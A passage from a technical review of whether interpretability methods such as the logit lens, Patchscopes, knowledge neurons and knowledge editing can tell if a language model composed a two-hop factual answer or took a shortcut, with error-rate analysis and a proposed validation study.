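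The researchers also strengthened both sets of neurons on questions the models had answered wrongly, which corrected 31% to 38% of the errors. They conclude that more than a third of reasoning failures come from problems recalling facts. But the second-hop neurons directly promote the right answer, so strengthening them could correct an error whatever its cause.

Strengthening only the first-hop neurons is a better test, because these neurons promote "General Motors" and not "Mary Barra". This corrected 18% of the errors in Mistral-7B and 21% in LLaMA3-8B, compared with 3% and 1% for random neurons. So in these two models, stronger recall of the first fact probably helps with some questions. In LLaMA2-7B, it corrected 20% of the errors, compared with 18% for random neurons, so there is little sign of an effect.

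The first-hop score can also miss composition. The researchers found these neurons when the model was about to output "General Motors". In a two-hop question, the model only has to use the company as input to the next step, which may involve different neurons. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggested that a similar mismatch between inputs and outputs explains why models failed to combine invented facts. A composed answer could therefore have a low first-hop score and a high second-hop score, and the researchers would class it as a shortcut.

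Recent work suggests that these problems come more from this particular score than from using neurons in general. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as features learned by a separate network, so a neuron-based analysis need not involve more components. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a Qwen model have a single role or a clearly dominant one. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each run increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

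They also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its most extreme activations, both positive and negative. An average over 25 neurons can hide this, because a score that is 10% lower could mean that every neuron responded slightly less or that two or three important ones stopped responding. The formula in the knowledge-neuron study also mishandles negative activations. In Llama and Mistral models, a neuron's activation is a gate multiplied by a second number that can be negative, but the formula includes only the gate. In Shone and Dunlap's example, the neuron that adds "John" does so when its activation is negative, which the gate alone wouldn't show.

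### How high does the bridge entity rank?

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate itself. They worked mainly with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and began with 18 tasks, such as going from a film to its director's birth year, or from an English word to its antonym in Spanish. They kept only the items for which the model got each step and the combination right, and dropped six tasks with fewer than ten such items. One of the dropped tasks, going from a song to its performer's birth year, was the most like the running example.

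At each layer, they used the logit lens on every token from the start of the query to the end of the prompt. They then ranked the whole vocabulary by probability and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate:

reciprocal rank = 1 / (position in the ranking).

The value is 1 if the intermediate is the top word, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth. Each item's score is the highest value at any of these layers and tokens. Like Yang and colleagues, Khandelwal and Pavlick use only the first token of a name, and they leave out items where the intermediate and the answer begin with the same token.

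For 82% of items, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. In four other models, the share was between 77% and 85%. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe the distribution as two-peaked, with the intermediate clearly visible in some items and practically absent in others.

Part of this gap comes from the scale. A score in the middle means that the intermediate's best position was between third and tenth, a range of eight places in a vocabulary of many thousands. We would expect few items to fall there even if signal strength varied smoothly, and 18% is quite a lot for such a narrow range. The two peaks are therefore weak evidence that the model has two separate ways of answering.

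The contrast between tasks is more convincing. The intermediate was visible for nearly every item in the Spanish antonym task, as when the model goes from "bogus" through "authentic" to "auténtico", but for almost none in the film task, where the model could go from *Cape Fear* to 1942 without any visible sign of Martin Scorsese. Its visibility differed even between similar arithmetic tasks, such as adding 10 and doubling the result versus adding 100 and doubling the result.

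But the logit lens may simply be better at showing antonyms than directors. "Authentic" is an ordinary word, while Scorsese's name takes several tokens and begins with a common first name. With Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues often found people and other entities in early layers where the logit lens did not. In the antonym task, "authentic" and "auténtico" also mean the same thing, so the English word might appear briefly on the way to the Spanish one even if the model doesn't treat translation as a separate step.

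### Why some tasks show no intermediate

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a possible reason for these differences in the vectors that the model uses for words. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, and another vector that the output layer uses to calculate its probability. For each task, they looked for a single vector v that leads from every input to its answer:

output vector of the answer ≈ embedding of the input + v.

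Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated v from 100 examples and tested how closely the result pointed towards the right answers for the remaining examples. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the signs of the intermediate were. The relationship was fairly strong, with r² = 0.65, so a straight line accounts for 65% of the variation between tasks. They suggest that the model has learned some two-step tasks as if they were single relations, and composes only when no direct mapping is available.

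This is a plausible account of direct routes that aren't guesses, but the correlation rests on only 12 tasks. With a version of Patchscopes in place of the logit lens, r² fell to 0.30. A good fit might also reflect how similar the answers are. Most film directors in such a dataset were born in the twentieth century, so a single vector could lead from any title to roughly the right group of numbers without capturing which director made the film.

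The visibility of the intermediate was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models can answer correctly whether or not the intermediate is visible.

They also tested whether the intermediates affect the answer. To do this, they moved hidden states between tasks with the same first step. For instance, they took a state from a run that turned one word into its German antonym and inserted it into a run that was turning another word into its Spanish antonym. If the state carries the first word's antonym, the model should give that antonym in Spanish.

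In the antonym tasks, the measure for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, while the measure for the expected Spanish word rose by 0.20 and the measure for its German equivalent rose by 0.24. The rise for the Spanish word is evidence that the state carried a usable antonym. But the much larger fall for the original answer shows that the insertion mostly disrupted that answer, and the rise for the German word shows that the state also carried the German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

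Comparing items within a task gives some support for the score. In two tasks that start from a product and its maker, inserted states had larger effects on items scoring at least 0.5 than on items scoring 0.2 or less. But in the arithmetic tasks, the inserted state mainly promoted the answer to the problem it came from, so it may have contained that answer rather than an intermediate result.

### Prompts that don't name the relations

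Khandelwal and Pavlick usually left the relations out of their prompts. The prompt contained ten examples that each paired a film with a year, followed by a new film. It didn't mention directors or births, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

The researchers deliberately left the two steps unnamed, because naming them might encourage the model to compose. But leaving them out might discourage composition, since ten pairs of films and years look like examples of one relation. A model could treat them that way even if it would first identify Scorsese when asked for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*.

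In another experiment, they added short instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." With these instructions, the compositionality gap narrowed faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. They measured only accuracy in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the instructions also made the intermediates more visible. We therefore can't infer from their film task results how the model would answer an ordinary benchmark question about the same film.

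### Three meanings of "composed"

The studies differ both in what they would call composed and in which questions they sort.

| Study | What would count as composed | Items sorted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Describing the bridge entity raises its recall, and raising recall makes the two-hop and one-hop answers more alike | All prompts, whether answered correctly or not | Up to 46% in LLaMA-2 7B |
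| *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* | The neurons for both facts pass a threshold | Correct answers for which the models know both facts | 56%, 61% and 72% in three models |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick | The intermediate ranks first or second at some layer and token | Correct answers for which the model gets every step right, in 12 tasks | 82% of items clearly show the intermediate or clearly don't |

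The 82% can't be compared with the other figures because it combines the items at both ends of the scale. The other two rows include versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with results of 46% and 61%. But Yang and colleagues included wrong answers and facts that the model may not have known. The knowledge-neuron study excluded both, and it used a version of the model trained to follow instructions and different questions, about very popular entities. Any of these differences could account for the 15-point gap, even if the two rules gave the same label to every question.

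The results also need different baselines. Yang and colleagues' rule would accept 25% of prompts by chance. Neither of the other studies measured how often its method would mistake a direct route for composition.

All three rules could make the same mistake on the running example. Suppose the model links "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono, but the title also activates a representation of John Lennon. His name could rank near the top of the logit lens, the first-hop neurons could respond to him, and the second-hop neurons could respond because the answer is Ono. Yang and colleagues' recall test would succeed too, and their consistency test might succeed by chance. All three rules would then classify the item as composed, although the model didn't use Lennon to reach the answer.

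## How often would such a label be wrong?

Counting the errors in a set of item labels requires knowing how the model reached each answer. Nobody knows this for a pretrained model's answers to ordinary benchmark questions, so any estimate of the error rate has to be indirect. The evidence comes from comparing questions a model gets right with questions it gets wrong, and from small models trained on data that researchers wrote themselves.

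### What counts as an error

Sensitivity is the share of composed items that a tester labels "composed". Specificity is the share of other items that the tester labels "not composed". A missed bridge lowers sensitivity because the model used John Lennon to reach Yoko Ono, but the method doesn't find him. A false bridge lowers specificity because the method finds Lennon, but the model took a direct route. This can happen even when the method reads the hidden states correctly, since Lennon may be present in them without the model using him.

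Someone who sees the label "composed" wants to know how likely it is to be right. This also depends on p, the share of items that the model really composed:

chance that "composed" is right = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. If the model composed its answers to half of the items, a "composed" label is right 80% of the time. If it composed only a fifth of them, the label is right 50% of the time. The label is therefore less trustworthy on a benchmark full of shortcuts, where testers most need it.

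Sensitivity and specificity measure validity, which is whether the labels match the routes. Repeatability is whether an item keeps its label when the tester changes the wording, layer, threshold or method. A rule that labeled every item "composed" would be perfectly repeatable but have a specificity of zero.

### Missed bridges

The answer entity, e3, gives a rough idea of how often Patchscopes misses an entity that is present. Even when a model was about to write e3, Biran and colleagues found it at the last token in only 71% to 86% of cases.

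If Patchscopes misses the bridge entity as often as it misses the answer, models recall the bridge more often than the published rates suggest. When LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge (e2) at the end of the description in 56% of cases and the answer (e3) at the last token in 73%. The corrected rate of bridge recall would be 0.56 / 0.73, or 77%, assuming that none of the 56% were chance hits. The bridge may also be harder for Patchscopes to detect than the answer, since the model doesn't have to write it.

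Biran and colleagues regard their results as lower bounds because their experiments look for positive signals. This is reasonable for estimating how often models recall the bridge at all, provided that chance hits are rare. But a tester who labels individual items must also label those without a signal. If LLaMA 2 7B had composed all of its right answers, labelling the ones without a signal "not composed" would mislabel 44% of all its right answers.

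Testers can also miss a bridge by reading the wrong token. In their study of chains of two to four hops, Yao and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts about 500 people. They then trained linear probes to find each bridge entity at every layer and token of four-hop questions, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The probes consistently found all the entities only at the last token before the answer. Replacing hidden states at earlier tokens had no effect on the answer.

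This model answered all 3,000 unseen test questions correctly. A tester who read only the end of the description, where Patchscopes most often finds the bridge in pretrained models, would have labelled most or all of those answers "not composed". Searching every token and layer would avoid this mistake, but each extra place searched raises the chance of finding the bridge by accident.

A model can even compose using a representation that it can't turn into a name. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on two-hop questions without the single facts behind them, but included some other single facts so that it could still learn to name entities. If the model had represented the bridge in a form it could name, it should also have been able to answer the missing one-hop questions.

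Early in training, the model answered some of them. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on unseen two-hop questions kept rising. It had apparently moved to a representation that worked for the second hop but no longer led to the entity's name. A method that relies on the output layer would probably miss many of these bridge entities.

### False bridges

The likelihood ratio shows how much a positive reading should change a tester's mind. It is the rate at which the method finds the bridge in composed items, divided by the rate in other items. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

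odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio.

Neither rate is known for pretrained models. As a first approximation, one can treat Biran and colleagues' right answers as composed and their wrong answers as not composed. For LLaMA 2 7B, Patchscopes found the bridge at the end of the description in 56% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.37. If the tester starts with even odds, finding the bridge raises the probability of composition from 50% to 58%.

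For LLaMA 3 8B, both rates were 46%, so their ratio is 1 and finding the bridge gives the tester no information. The table shows the same calculation for all six models and both tokens, starting from 50%.

| Model | Ratio at end of description | Probability of composition | Ratio at last token | Probability of composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1.37 | 58% | 1.14 | 53% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 1.02 | 51% | 0.92 | 48% |
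| LLaMA 3 8B | 1.00 | 50% | 1.48 | 60% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1.11 | 53% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.96 | 49% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Pythia 12B | 1.20 | 54% | 1.57 | 61% |

To go from 50% to 90% confidence that an item was composed, a tester would need a ratio of 9, and the best ratio in the table is 1.57. To reach 9, a method that found the bridge in 90% of composed items would have to find it in no more than 10% of the others.

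Failing to find the bridge is no more informative. This happened in 44% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones in LLaMA 2 7B, so a failure lowers the probability of composition from 50% to 43%.

Sampling error doesn't explain the method's weak result. Biran and colleagues tested 388 right and 351 wrong answers for LLaMA 2 7B, which puts the ratio between about 1.2 and 1.6 with 95% confidence, and even the top of that range gives only 61%.

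### Why wrong answers are an imperfect stand-in

A tester who labels right answers needs to know how often the model recalls the bridge when it reached a right answer directly. Wrong answers are a different group, and many of them may be failed compositions, in which the model identified Lennon too late to find his wife. Such cases raise the rate of bridge recall among wrong answers, so the ratios in the table could be too low.

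They could also be too high. Questions that a model answers through a direct link are probably about well-known entities that appear together in many texts. "Imagine" may evoke Lennon especially strongly because the song, the singer and his wife are all famous. If so, false bridges would be more common among shortcut answers than among wrong ones.

The right answers are also a mixture of composed and direct ones. Suppose that LLaMA 2 7B composed only half of them, and that the bridge appeared in 41% of the direct ones, as it did in the wrong answers. The bridge must then have appeared in 71% of the composed ones, since the average was 56%. The ratio of the composed rate to the direct rate is then 1.73, up from the ratio for right and wrong answers, and a positive reading raises the tester's estimate of the chance that the model composed from 50% to 63%. The same correction changes nothing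 for LLaMA 3 8B, because its right and wrong answers showed no difference.

The two groups also contain different questions. Biran and colleagues checked the second fact only for wrong answers. For each type of bridge entity, they sampled up to 100 right answers and up to 50 wrong ones, so types with many examples have different weights in the two groups.

This kind of imbalance can create an apparent difference where none exists. When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all their tasks, the intermediate had a much clearer peak in right answers than in wrong ones. When they looked at each task separately, the intermediate was also clearly present in many wrong answers. They concluded that the pooled difference probably came from the mix of tasks.

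### Models whose route is known

Researchers can work out a model's route to an answer when they control all its training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 random facts about each of 2,000 invented entities. In the main run, the training data also included 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact used to build them.

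After 14,000 steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but it had never got more than 9.2% of the unseen ones right. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of the unseen ones, a delayed generalisation called grokking. Because the facts are random, associations and common answers don't help with unseen questions. The model therefore most likely recited the answers to its training questions early in training, but later it could combine the facts.

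Wang and colleagues followed 300 training questions through this change. The model answered them correctly throughout, and the bridge entity was always prominent in the logit lens. But replacing the hidden state that contained the bridge had very little effect on the answers at first and a large effect by the end. A tester using the logit lens would have given these questions much the same labels at both stages, although the route had changed.

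Ye and colleagues measured this using nearly the same data and the same size of model. They applied the logit lens at layer 5, at the token for the first relation. They could read the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases while the model was still reciting answers, in 98.8% once it could answer new combinations, and in 99.9% later.

If we count every answer in the early stage as direct and every answer in the next stage as composed, the logit lens has a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 7.9%. The likelihood ratio is 1.07, so finding the bridge raises the probability that an answer was composed from 50% to only 52%. Ye and colleagues also inserted the hidden state into another question and let the model finish the run, much as Patchscopes does. This method found the bridge in 97.1% of cases in the early stage and 99.9% in the next, so it separated the stages even less well.

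The bridge is readable early because these questions give the head entity, then the first relation, then the second. At the first relation, the model has no information about whether a second one will follow. Its hidden state is the same as for the one-hop question, which it has learned to answer with the name of the bridge.

English allows this order too. In "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the hidden state at "performer" is the same whether the next word is "spouse" or "birthplace". A tester who finds Lennon in that state therefore can't tell which route the model takes after it reads "spouse".

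A bridge swap did much better in the same model. Ye and colleagues counted a swap as a success only if the model gave the answer obtained by applying the original question's second relation to the inserted bridge. In the early stage, the swap almost never worked at any layer or token. After the model learned to compose, it worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation. This is the best evidence that a causal test can have high specificity, at least in a small model with no other routes that could confuse the result.

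Zhang and colleagues used the same design in their 2026 study, with separate test sets of up to 3,000 questions, grouped by how each fact had appeared in training. Once their model could compose, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe the early stage differently, however. At a checkpoint from 3,000 steps, they found that the answer was already probable but the bridge entity wasn't yet clearly formed, so the logit lens would have correctly suggested a direct route. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Zhang and colleagues plotted the bridge's probability, whereas Ye and colleagues counted how often they decoded the right entity. An entity can be the most probable of 2,000 and still have a low probability, so the choice of measure might decide whether the same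 hidden state counts as a false bridge.

A model can answer unseen questions correctly without a readable bridge. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that reuse the same parameters in different layers, and marked each run "Bridge found" if the logit lens showed the right entity. Some facts were reserved for testing. When the training data included two-hop questions with the reserved facts in both positions, every right answer to a new combination had a readable bridge.

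When the training data used the reserved facts only as second hops, the model still learned to answer the new combinations, but not through a correctly recovered bridge. He et al. call this "fake" grokking. They found that such models could later memorise new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

Alternatively, the logit lens may have failed to detect the bridge entity. The facts in these experiments are random, so a model can hardly answer a new combination correctly without some information that identifies the bridge entity. The model may have stored this information in a form that the output layer can't decode, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment. If so, a tester would wrongly label nearly all of the model's right answers "not composed".

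None of these studies publishes error rates for single items. Wang and colleagues averaged over 300 questions, and Yao and colleagues measured the average fall in the right answer's probability over 3,000. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report success rates for whole stages of training. He and colleagues mark individual runs, but they use the logit lens to decide which runs have a bridge, so those marks can't measure how often the logit lens is wrong. The figures of 98.8% and 7.9% are the closest available substitute, and they depend on treating each stage as pure.

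### Would the same rates apply to a pretrained model?

The false-bridge rate of 92% is probably near the upper end of what testers would find elsewhere. In most of these experiments, every entity is a single token and the second relation comes last, and both features make the bridge easy to read. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", by contrast, "spouse" comes first, so the model can start retrieving a spouse when it reaches the song. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes and found the bridge at the end of the description in 41% to 78% of cases where the model answered wrongly.

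Longer names don't seem to be a fundamental obstacle. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with two-token names, where many entities shared one of the tokens, as people share a first name or surname. A probe identified the second token of the bridge entity's name perfectly once the model had learned to compose, but less reliably before that. Checking the whole name might therefore separate the two routes a little better than checking only its beginning.

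Larger models could be harder to label. Ye and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same data and found that its representations of each bridge entity became consistent well before it could use them for the second hop. In their smaller model, the two developed together. Such a delay produces more questions for which the model represents the bridge entity but does not use it.

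A pretrained model also has many routes available at once. The small models recite nearly everything at one stage and compose at another, while a commercial model might compose the answer to one question, recite the next and do both on a third. Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance for large models, because those have far richer knowledge. The experiments show convincingly that a bridge can be readable without being used, but they can't show how often this happens when Llama or Claude answers a benchmark question.

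### Solid averages and weak verdicts

A method can produce a reliable average and still be of little use for any single question. Suppose a method finds the bridge in 56% of 1,000 composed items and 41% of 1,000 direct ones. The difference of 15 percentage points is almost seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A researcher could safely conclude that composition makes the bridge easier to find.

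If the tester uses the same readings to label each item, 560 of the composed items and 590 of the direct ones get the correct label, which is 1,150 out of 2,000, or 57.5%. Tossing a coin would get 50%. Testing 100,000 items of each kind would measure the average difference far more precisely, but the labels would still be right only 57.5% of the time.

Readings from neighbouring layers share most of their information, so combining them helps less than combining independent readings would. If the title "Imagine" evokes Lennon at layer 9 for reasons unrelated to the question, it will probably do so at layer 10 as well. Even if the readings' errors were independent, a tester starting from even odds would need ten positive readings, each with a ratio of 1.37, to reach 95%.

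### Would a second reading give the same label?

Little is known about how repeatable item labels are. Earlier experiments showed that rewording a two-hop question can change whether a small model answers it correctly, but they didn't compare labels across wordings. Khandelwal and Pavlick tried several prompt templates and found no significant difference in accuracy, but that comparison also tested answers rather than labels.

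They repeated their internal analysis with a version of Patchscopes. Its prompt consists of random words, each written twice, and ends with a placeholder for the hidden state, so the model tends to repeat whatever the state represents. Tasks that looked composed under the logit lens generally still did, but the paper doesn't report how many items would change label.

Their results do allow a rough estimate of how often the choice of threshold would change the label. In one model, the intermediate's reciprocal rank was between 0.1 and 0.5 on 18% of items. A tester who labels an item "composed" when this score is at least 0.1 would disagree on all of those items with a tester who requires 0.5. In the other four models, they would disagree on 15% to 23% of items.

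Disagreement between two testers puts a lower limit on their average error rate. Whenever they give an item different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 18% of items, their error rates average at least 9%. Both rates could be much higher, because the testers may also be wrong on items where they agree.

In Ye and colleagues' early stage, when the model was reciting its answers, the logit lens found the bridge in 92.1% of cases and the longer test found it in 97.1%. If the two methods were used on the same cases, both must have found it in at least 89% of them. A tester who labeled an answer "composed" whenever both methods found the bridge would have been wrong nearly every time.

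Testers can also agree often by chance. Two testers who each label 80% of items "composed" at random would agree on 68% of them. A repeatability study should therefore report how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, separately for wordings, layers, thresholds and methods.

### How to test a labelling method

A validation study needs correct answers known to come from either composition or a shortcut, produced by a model similar to those whose answers people want to label. Researchers could further train an open pretrained model on facts about invented people. Some of these facts would allow only composition, while others would also provide a shortcut.

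For the planted compositions, researchers could teach the model an invented person's favourite programming language, such as Scala, and then ask who created that person's favourite language, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* did. If the model answers correctly far more often than it does for people whose favourite language it never learned, it must be composing most of its right answers. They should avoid relations with few possible answers, because lucky guesses would otherwise be counted as compositions.

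The planted shortcuts are more difficult because the model has to know both single facts and still answer through a direct link from the person to the creator. If it were taught the direct link without Scala, the bridge would be absent and any method could pass. Researchers can check that the model uses the direct link by making some of the links false. Half of the people would get a link to the right creator and half a link to somebody else, with the same number of training sentences for each.

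*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with shortcuts planted in the passages that accompany questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark. The models had learned to reason in hidden states instead of words. Those trained with shortcuts had an accuracy close to 100% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no shortcut, and almost zero when the shortcut pointed to a wrong answer. Models trained without shortcuts scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

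If a model follows nearly all the false links, it probably relies on the true ones too. The labelling test would then use only the planted compositions and the people with true links. All the answers would be right, so nobody could tell an item's group from its answer. The model might still use both routes on some items with true links. The researchers could estimate how many by removing the bridge and measuring how much the probability of the answer falls, and put the doubtful items in a separate group.

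The two groups should match in everything except the route. If the names in one group were longer, or the model were more confident of its answers there, a labelling rule could succeed by detecting that difference. The researchers should choose layers, tokens and thresholds on one set of items and measure errors on a second set that has different people, bridge entities and relations. Each item in the second set should appear in several wordings, including "the creator of her favourite language" and "her favourite language's creator".

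The people who assign the labels should commit to a labeling rule in advance and receive the items in random order, without knowing which are planted shortcuts. About 400 shortcut items would be enough to measure a false-bridge rate of 10% to within three percentage points. The results should include sensitivity and specificity for each type of relation, since a method that works for relations involving programming languages may fail for relations involving years.

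Facts learned in a short period of extra training may be stored differently from facts learned throughout pretraining. A more convincing study would therefore mix the planted texts into the original training data of an open model. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this by training small models from scratch on natural-language facts from Wikidata, controlling which pairs of facts appeared together. Their models that reuse layers correctly answered 62% to 66% of questions in which neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training question. Those correct answers would be a good source of composed items with real names.

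## Do the labels predict anything beyond the answer itself?

An item's label is useful only if it predicts something we couldn't predict from the model's correct answer alone. The most obvious thing to predict is how the model will answer when one of the facts changes.

### Changing the first fact

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it names Dolly Parton as the performer of "Imagine", then asks for the spouse of the song's performer. A composed answer should change from Yoko Ono to Carl Dean, while a direct answer should stay the same. A bridge swap tests the same prediction by altering a hidden state during one run. Editing changes the model's weights, so the effect should carry over to every question about the song's performer, and the tester can check the prediction from the model's answers alone.

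The forecast applies only if the edit has worked and the model knows who Parton's husband was. It is also easier to interpret when the edit changes the first fact rather than the second. If the engineer changed Lennon's wife instead, a composed answer should still change to match the edit, but it would be the same name that the edit had taught the model to say. This problem is common in MQuAKE-CF-3K, a benchmark of 3,000 multi-hop questions for testing edited models. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports that in 1,852 items an edited object is also the final answer.

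### Old answers that survive an edit

*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this benchmark to look for direct links between the first and last entities of a chain. It first counted how often the two entities appear in the same paragraph of Wikipedia. More than two-thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, the two entities, Twitter and the United States, appeared together 35,435 times.

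They then compared neurons. With much the same method as the knowledge-neuron study, they found the MLP neurons that contributed most to the answer to each multi-hop question and to the answers to its single-hop questions. Their measure of overlap is

O = (neurons important for both) / (neurons important for the single-hop questions).

A model that composes should reuse the neurons it uses for the single facts, so Ju and colleagues took low overlap as a sign of a shortcut. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the overlap was 2.89% for pairs that co-occurred more than ten times and 3.41% for the rest. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the overlap rose to 3.46% and 3.61%. These differences are in the expected direction, but a gap of about half a percentage point is far too small to classify individual questions. With a looser threshold for important neurons, written reasoning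 no longer raised the overlap for the rarer pairs.

As a more direct test, Ju and colleagues changed the facts with three editing methods (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when a model gave the new answer to every single-hop question but the old answer to the multi-hop one. The table shows the percentage of items with at least one new (correct) answer and the percentage with at least one shortcut failure. An item can count in both columns.

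| Model, editor | All items: new | All items: old | Frequent pairs: new | Frequent pairs: old | Frequent pairs after erasing: new | Frequent pairs after erasing: old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 23.0 | 19.0 | 29.2 | 25.8 | 29.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 8.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 9.0 | 19.2 | 12.5 | 25.9 | 14.1 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEND | 20.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 23.8 | 21.5 |
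| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 12.2 | 24.1 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 19.2 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 12.6 | 21.6 | 17.5 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 22.1 |

Among the items where every single-hop edit worked, 24% to 37% still produced the old answer at least once, which is the behavior forecast for shortcut answers.

Pairs that co-occurred more than ten times kept the old answer more often than average. They also followed the edit more often than average, in all six rows. In four of the rows, the number of old answers per new answer was lower for these pairs. Models may handle famous entities better whichever route they take. Ju and colleagues found that average co-occurrence was highest where the old answer came back in all three wordings, but a few pairs like Twitter and the United States can dominate such an average.

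The last two columns show the results after the researchers erased the shortcuts by setting to zero the neurons that mattered for the multi-hop question in all three wordings. Old answers became less common in every row, by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points, while new answers rose by at most 2.7 points. In LLaMA-2 with MEND, where old answers fell most, new answers also fell slightly, so erasing the neurons seems mainly to have replaced one wrong answer with another. The neurons were also chosen for promoting the old answer, so silencing them would weaken that answer whether the model composed it or reached it directly.

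*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where internal evidence and behaviour conflict. The researchers looked for circuits, the sets of attention heads and MLP layers that a model needs for a given answer. The circuits for two-hop questions contained 83% of the components in the first hop's circuit and 70% of those in the second hop's, which suggests composition. Yet when the researchers deleted the first-hop text, leaving only the first entity and the second relation, GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still give the right answer. This is like completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

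They illustrate the effect with only one example, so it is unclear how common it is, and they found much less of it in models with further alignment training. The example does show that a model can reuse the components for both facts when answering a question and still not need the words that link them. The overlap is much higher than Ju and colleagues' 3%, probably because a whole head or layer serves more facts than a single neuron does.

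### When the edit is at fault

Ju and colleagues reasoned that if a model has learned every new fact and still gives the old multi-hop answer, it must have taken a shortcut. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* suggests that the model may instead have composed the answer from the old bridge entity.

Its author, Zhiyun Shi, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on new facts, such as that gelato comes from Portugal. The edited models stated the new facts almost perfectly, but when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the model still answered "Rome". Shi compared the hidden state at the end of the bridge's description with the states the original model has when it reads the names of the old and new entities. In a late layer, the hidden state was closer to the new entity's on only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit, so inside two-hop questions the model mostly still represented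 the old entity.

Shi then replaced the bridge's hidden state with the original model's state for the new entity. Accuracy on the edited two-hop questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%, so the second hop had already been working. Under Ju and colleagues' rule, "Rome" would count as a shortcut failure, although going from gelato to Italy to Rome is a valid composition from an outdated fact.

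To fix this, Shi added a term to the training loss that pulls the bridge's hidden state towards the state for the new entity. On two-hop questions that the unedited models had answered correctly, this raised the share of answers that followed the edit from 35–37% under ordinary fine-tuning to 68–81% across three models. The original answers, and whatever routes produced them, were the same in both cases, so much of the apparent failure to follow edits came from the editing method.

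A better editor can also make a direct link look like composition. When Shi used the method to rewrite facts the model already knew, the model correctly answered 74% of 50 two-hop questions it had previously failed, apparently because the edit made composition possible. So even when an answer changes to match such an edit, the original answer may have come from a direct link.

Other methods vary just as much. ROME changes one MLP layer so that it turns the vector for the subject, k, into a vector v* for the new object. In its simplest form, the change to the layer's weight matrix W is

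ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME to different layers of GPT-J. The model answered 28.3% of the two-hop questions correctly when they edited the first fact at layer 5, but only 3.3% when they edited it at layer 20. The layer 20 edit may come after the layers where the model looks up the second hop. The late edits also generalized poorly to rewordings of the single-hop question.

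*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares editing methods on multi-hop questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly before the edits. After fine-tuning, the model could state 97% of the new facts but answered only 2% of the multi-hop questions correctly. ROME reached 29%, and the paper's own method, which edits two groups of layers, reached 58%. The prompts encouraged written reasoning, so the scores do not reflect latent reasoning alone. Still, a tester who relied on fine-tuning would have concluded that almost none of the original answers were composed.

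Many failures fit neither forecast. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* edited a model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China. When asked for the currency or capital of his home country, the model answered "China". He, Chen and colleagues saw the same thing with ROME. Removing the new bridge entity from the edited model's output raised the number of correct two-hop answers from 85 to 121, compared with a rise from 121 to 125 in the unedited model.

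In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues edited a model to change a man's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, so the answer should have become "London". One editing method produced "Moscow", another "Birmingham" and a third "not known". These answers show that the edits disturbed the model, but not whether it had composed the original answer.

### Testing the forecast on labelled items

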